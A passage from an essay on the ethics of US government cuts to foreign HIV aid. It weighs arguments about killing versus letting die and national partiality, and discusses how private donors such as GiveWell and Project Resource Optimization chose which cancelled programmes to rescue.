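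Sunstein and Vermeule's premise that governments can't avoid choosing is also true of individuals. Someone who decides not to give to charity has made a choice, but defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die still think it matters whether he has harmed anyone. Having to choose therefore can't be what makes governments different from individuals.

Governments do differ from private people in another way, which supports part of the conclusion. The usual defence of letting others die is that a person's body, money and time are their own. A government has no life of its own to lead, so it can't refuse to save people for the reasons a private person can, though it may still be bound by a constraint against killing them.

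A donor government can say that the money belongs to its citizens and that it owes them more than it owes people abroad. Most people accept some version of this. A state makes its citizens obey its laws and pay its taxes, and in return it has duties to them that it doesn't have to Zambians. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument concerned a state's duty to protect people who live under its laws. But even the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that socioeconomic justice applies only among people who share a state, thought that rich countries have humanitarian duties to people in desperate need elsewhere.

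The American government could put its own citizens first by a very wide margin and still have no good reason to end its HIV aid. American transport regulators consider it worth spending more than $13 million to prevent one death on American roads. The Center for Global Development estimates that American HIV aid saves a life for $3,883. If the government valued an American's life 1,000 times as much as a foreigner's, it should still be willing to pay $13,000 to save a foreigner, more than three times what HIV aid costs per life saved. The aid would stop being worthwhile only if an American counted for about 3,300 times as much.

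### Choosing which programmes to rescue

A funder who judges decisions by net benefit will consider cutting a programme and refusing to start one equally bad if the consequences are the same. If saving a life costs $3,883, withholding $1 billion of HIV aid leads to about 258,000 deaths whether the money was for existing patients or new ones, as long as nobody else steps in. But the consequences are seldom the same, because stopping a programme also wastes trained staff, breaks supply chains and costs money. According to press reports, internal State Department estimates put the cost of closing USAID at up to $6 billion, about as much as the US government had been spending each year on HIV abroad.

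Private donors who wanted to repair some of the damage had to choose among thousands of cancelled programmes. Several former USAID employees formed Project Resource Optimization to help them. The group contacted organisations that had lost grants and looked for programmes that had good evidence of saving lives at a low cost, would close soon without new money, and could survive on an amount that private donors could realistically provide. By September 2025, the Associated Press reported, donors had given more than $110 million to the roughly 80 projects on the group's list. By then, GiveWell had also made grants worth more than $30 million in response to the cuts.

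An interrupted programme can be unusually good value because someone else has already paid for part of it. Suppose a $10 million malnutrition programme would save 2,000 children, at $5,000 each. The government cancels the grant after spending $8 million on food, staff and warehouses. A donor who provides the last $2 million saves the 2,000 children for $1,000 each.

A rescue can also achieve less than it seems to, because the government might have restored the programme anyway, as it did with some of those it cancelled. If the chance of that was one in two, the expected cost of saving a child in the example rises to $2,000. That would still be a bargain, but the donor would have to find out quickly whether the government was going to restore the programme, since staff leave and food spoils in the meantime.

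Choosing by cost-effectiveness meant leaving some existing patients without help when the same money would save more people elsewhere. That would be hard to accept from the donor who had started their treatment, but it is easier to accept from GiveWell, which had not made these patients depend on it and was no more responsible for them than for anyone else it could help.

Private money could cover only a small part of the loss. The $110 million equals about 1.5% of the fall in USAID's spending that year. The Center for Global Development listed twelve large lifesaving awards that the government had cancelled and not passed to the State Department. The government had committed $2.5 billion to those twelve alone, a sum that only governments could replace.
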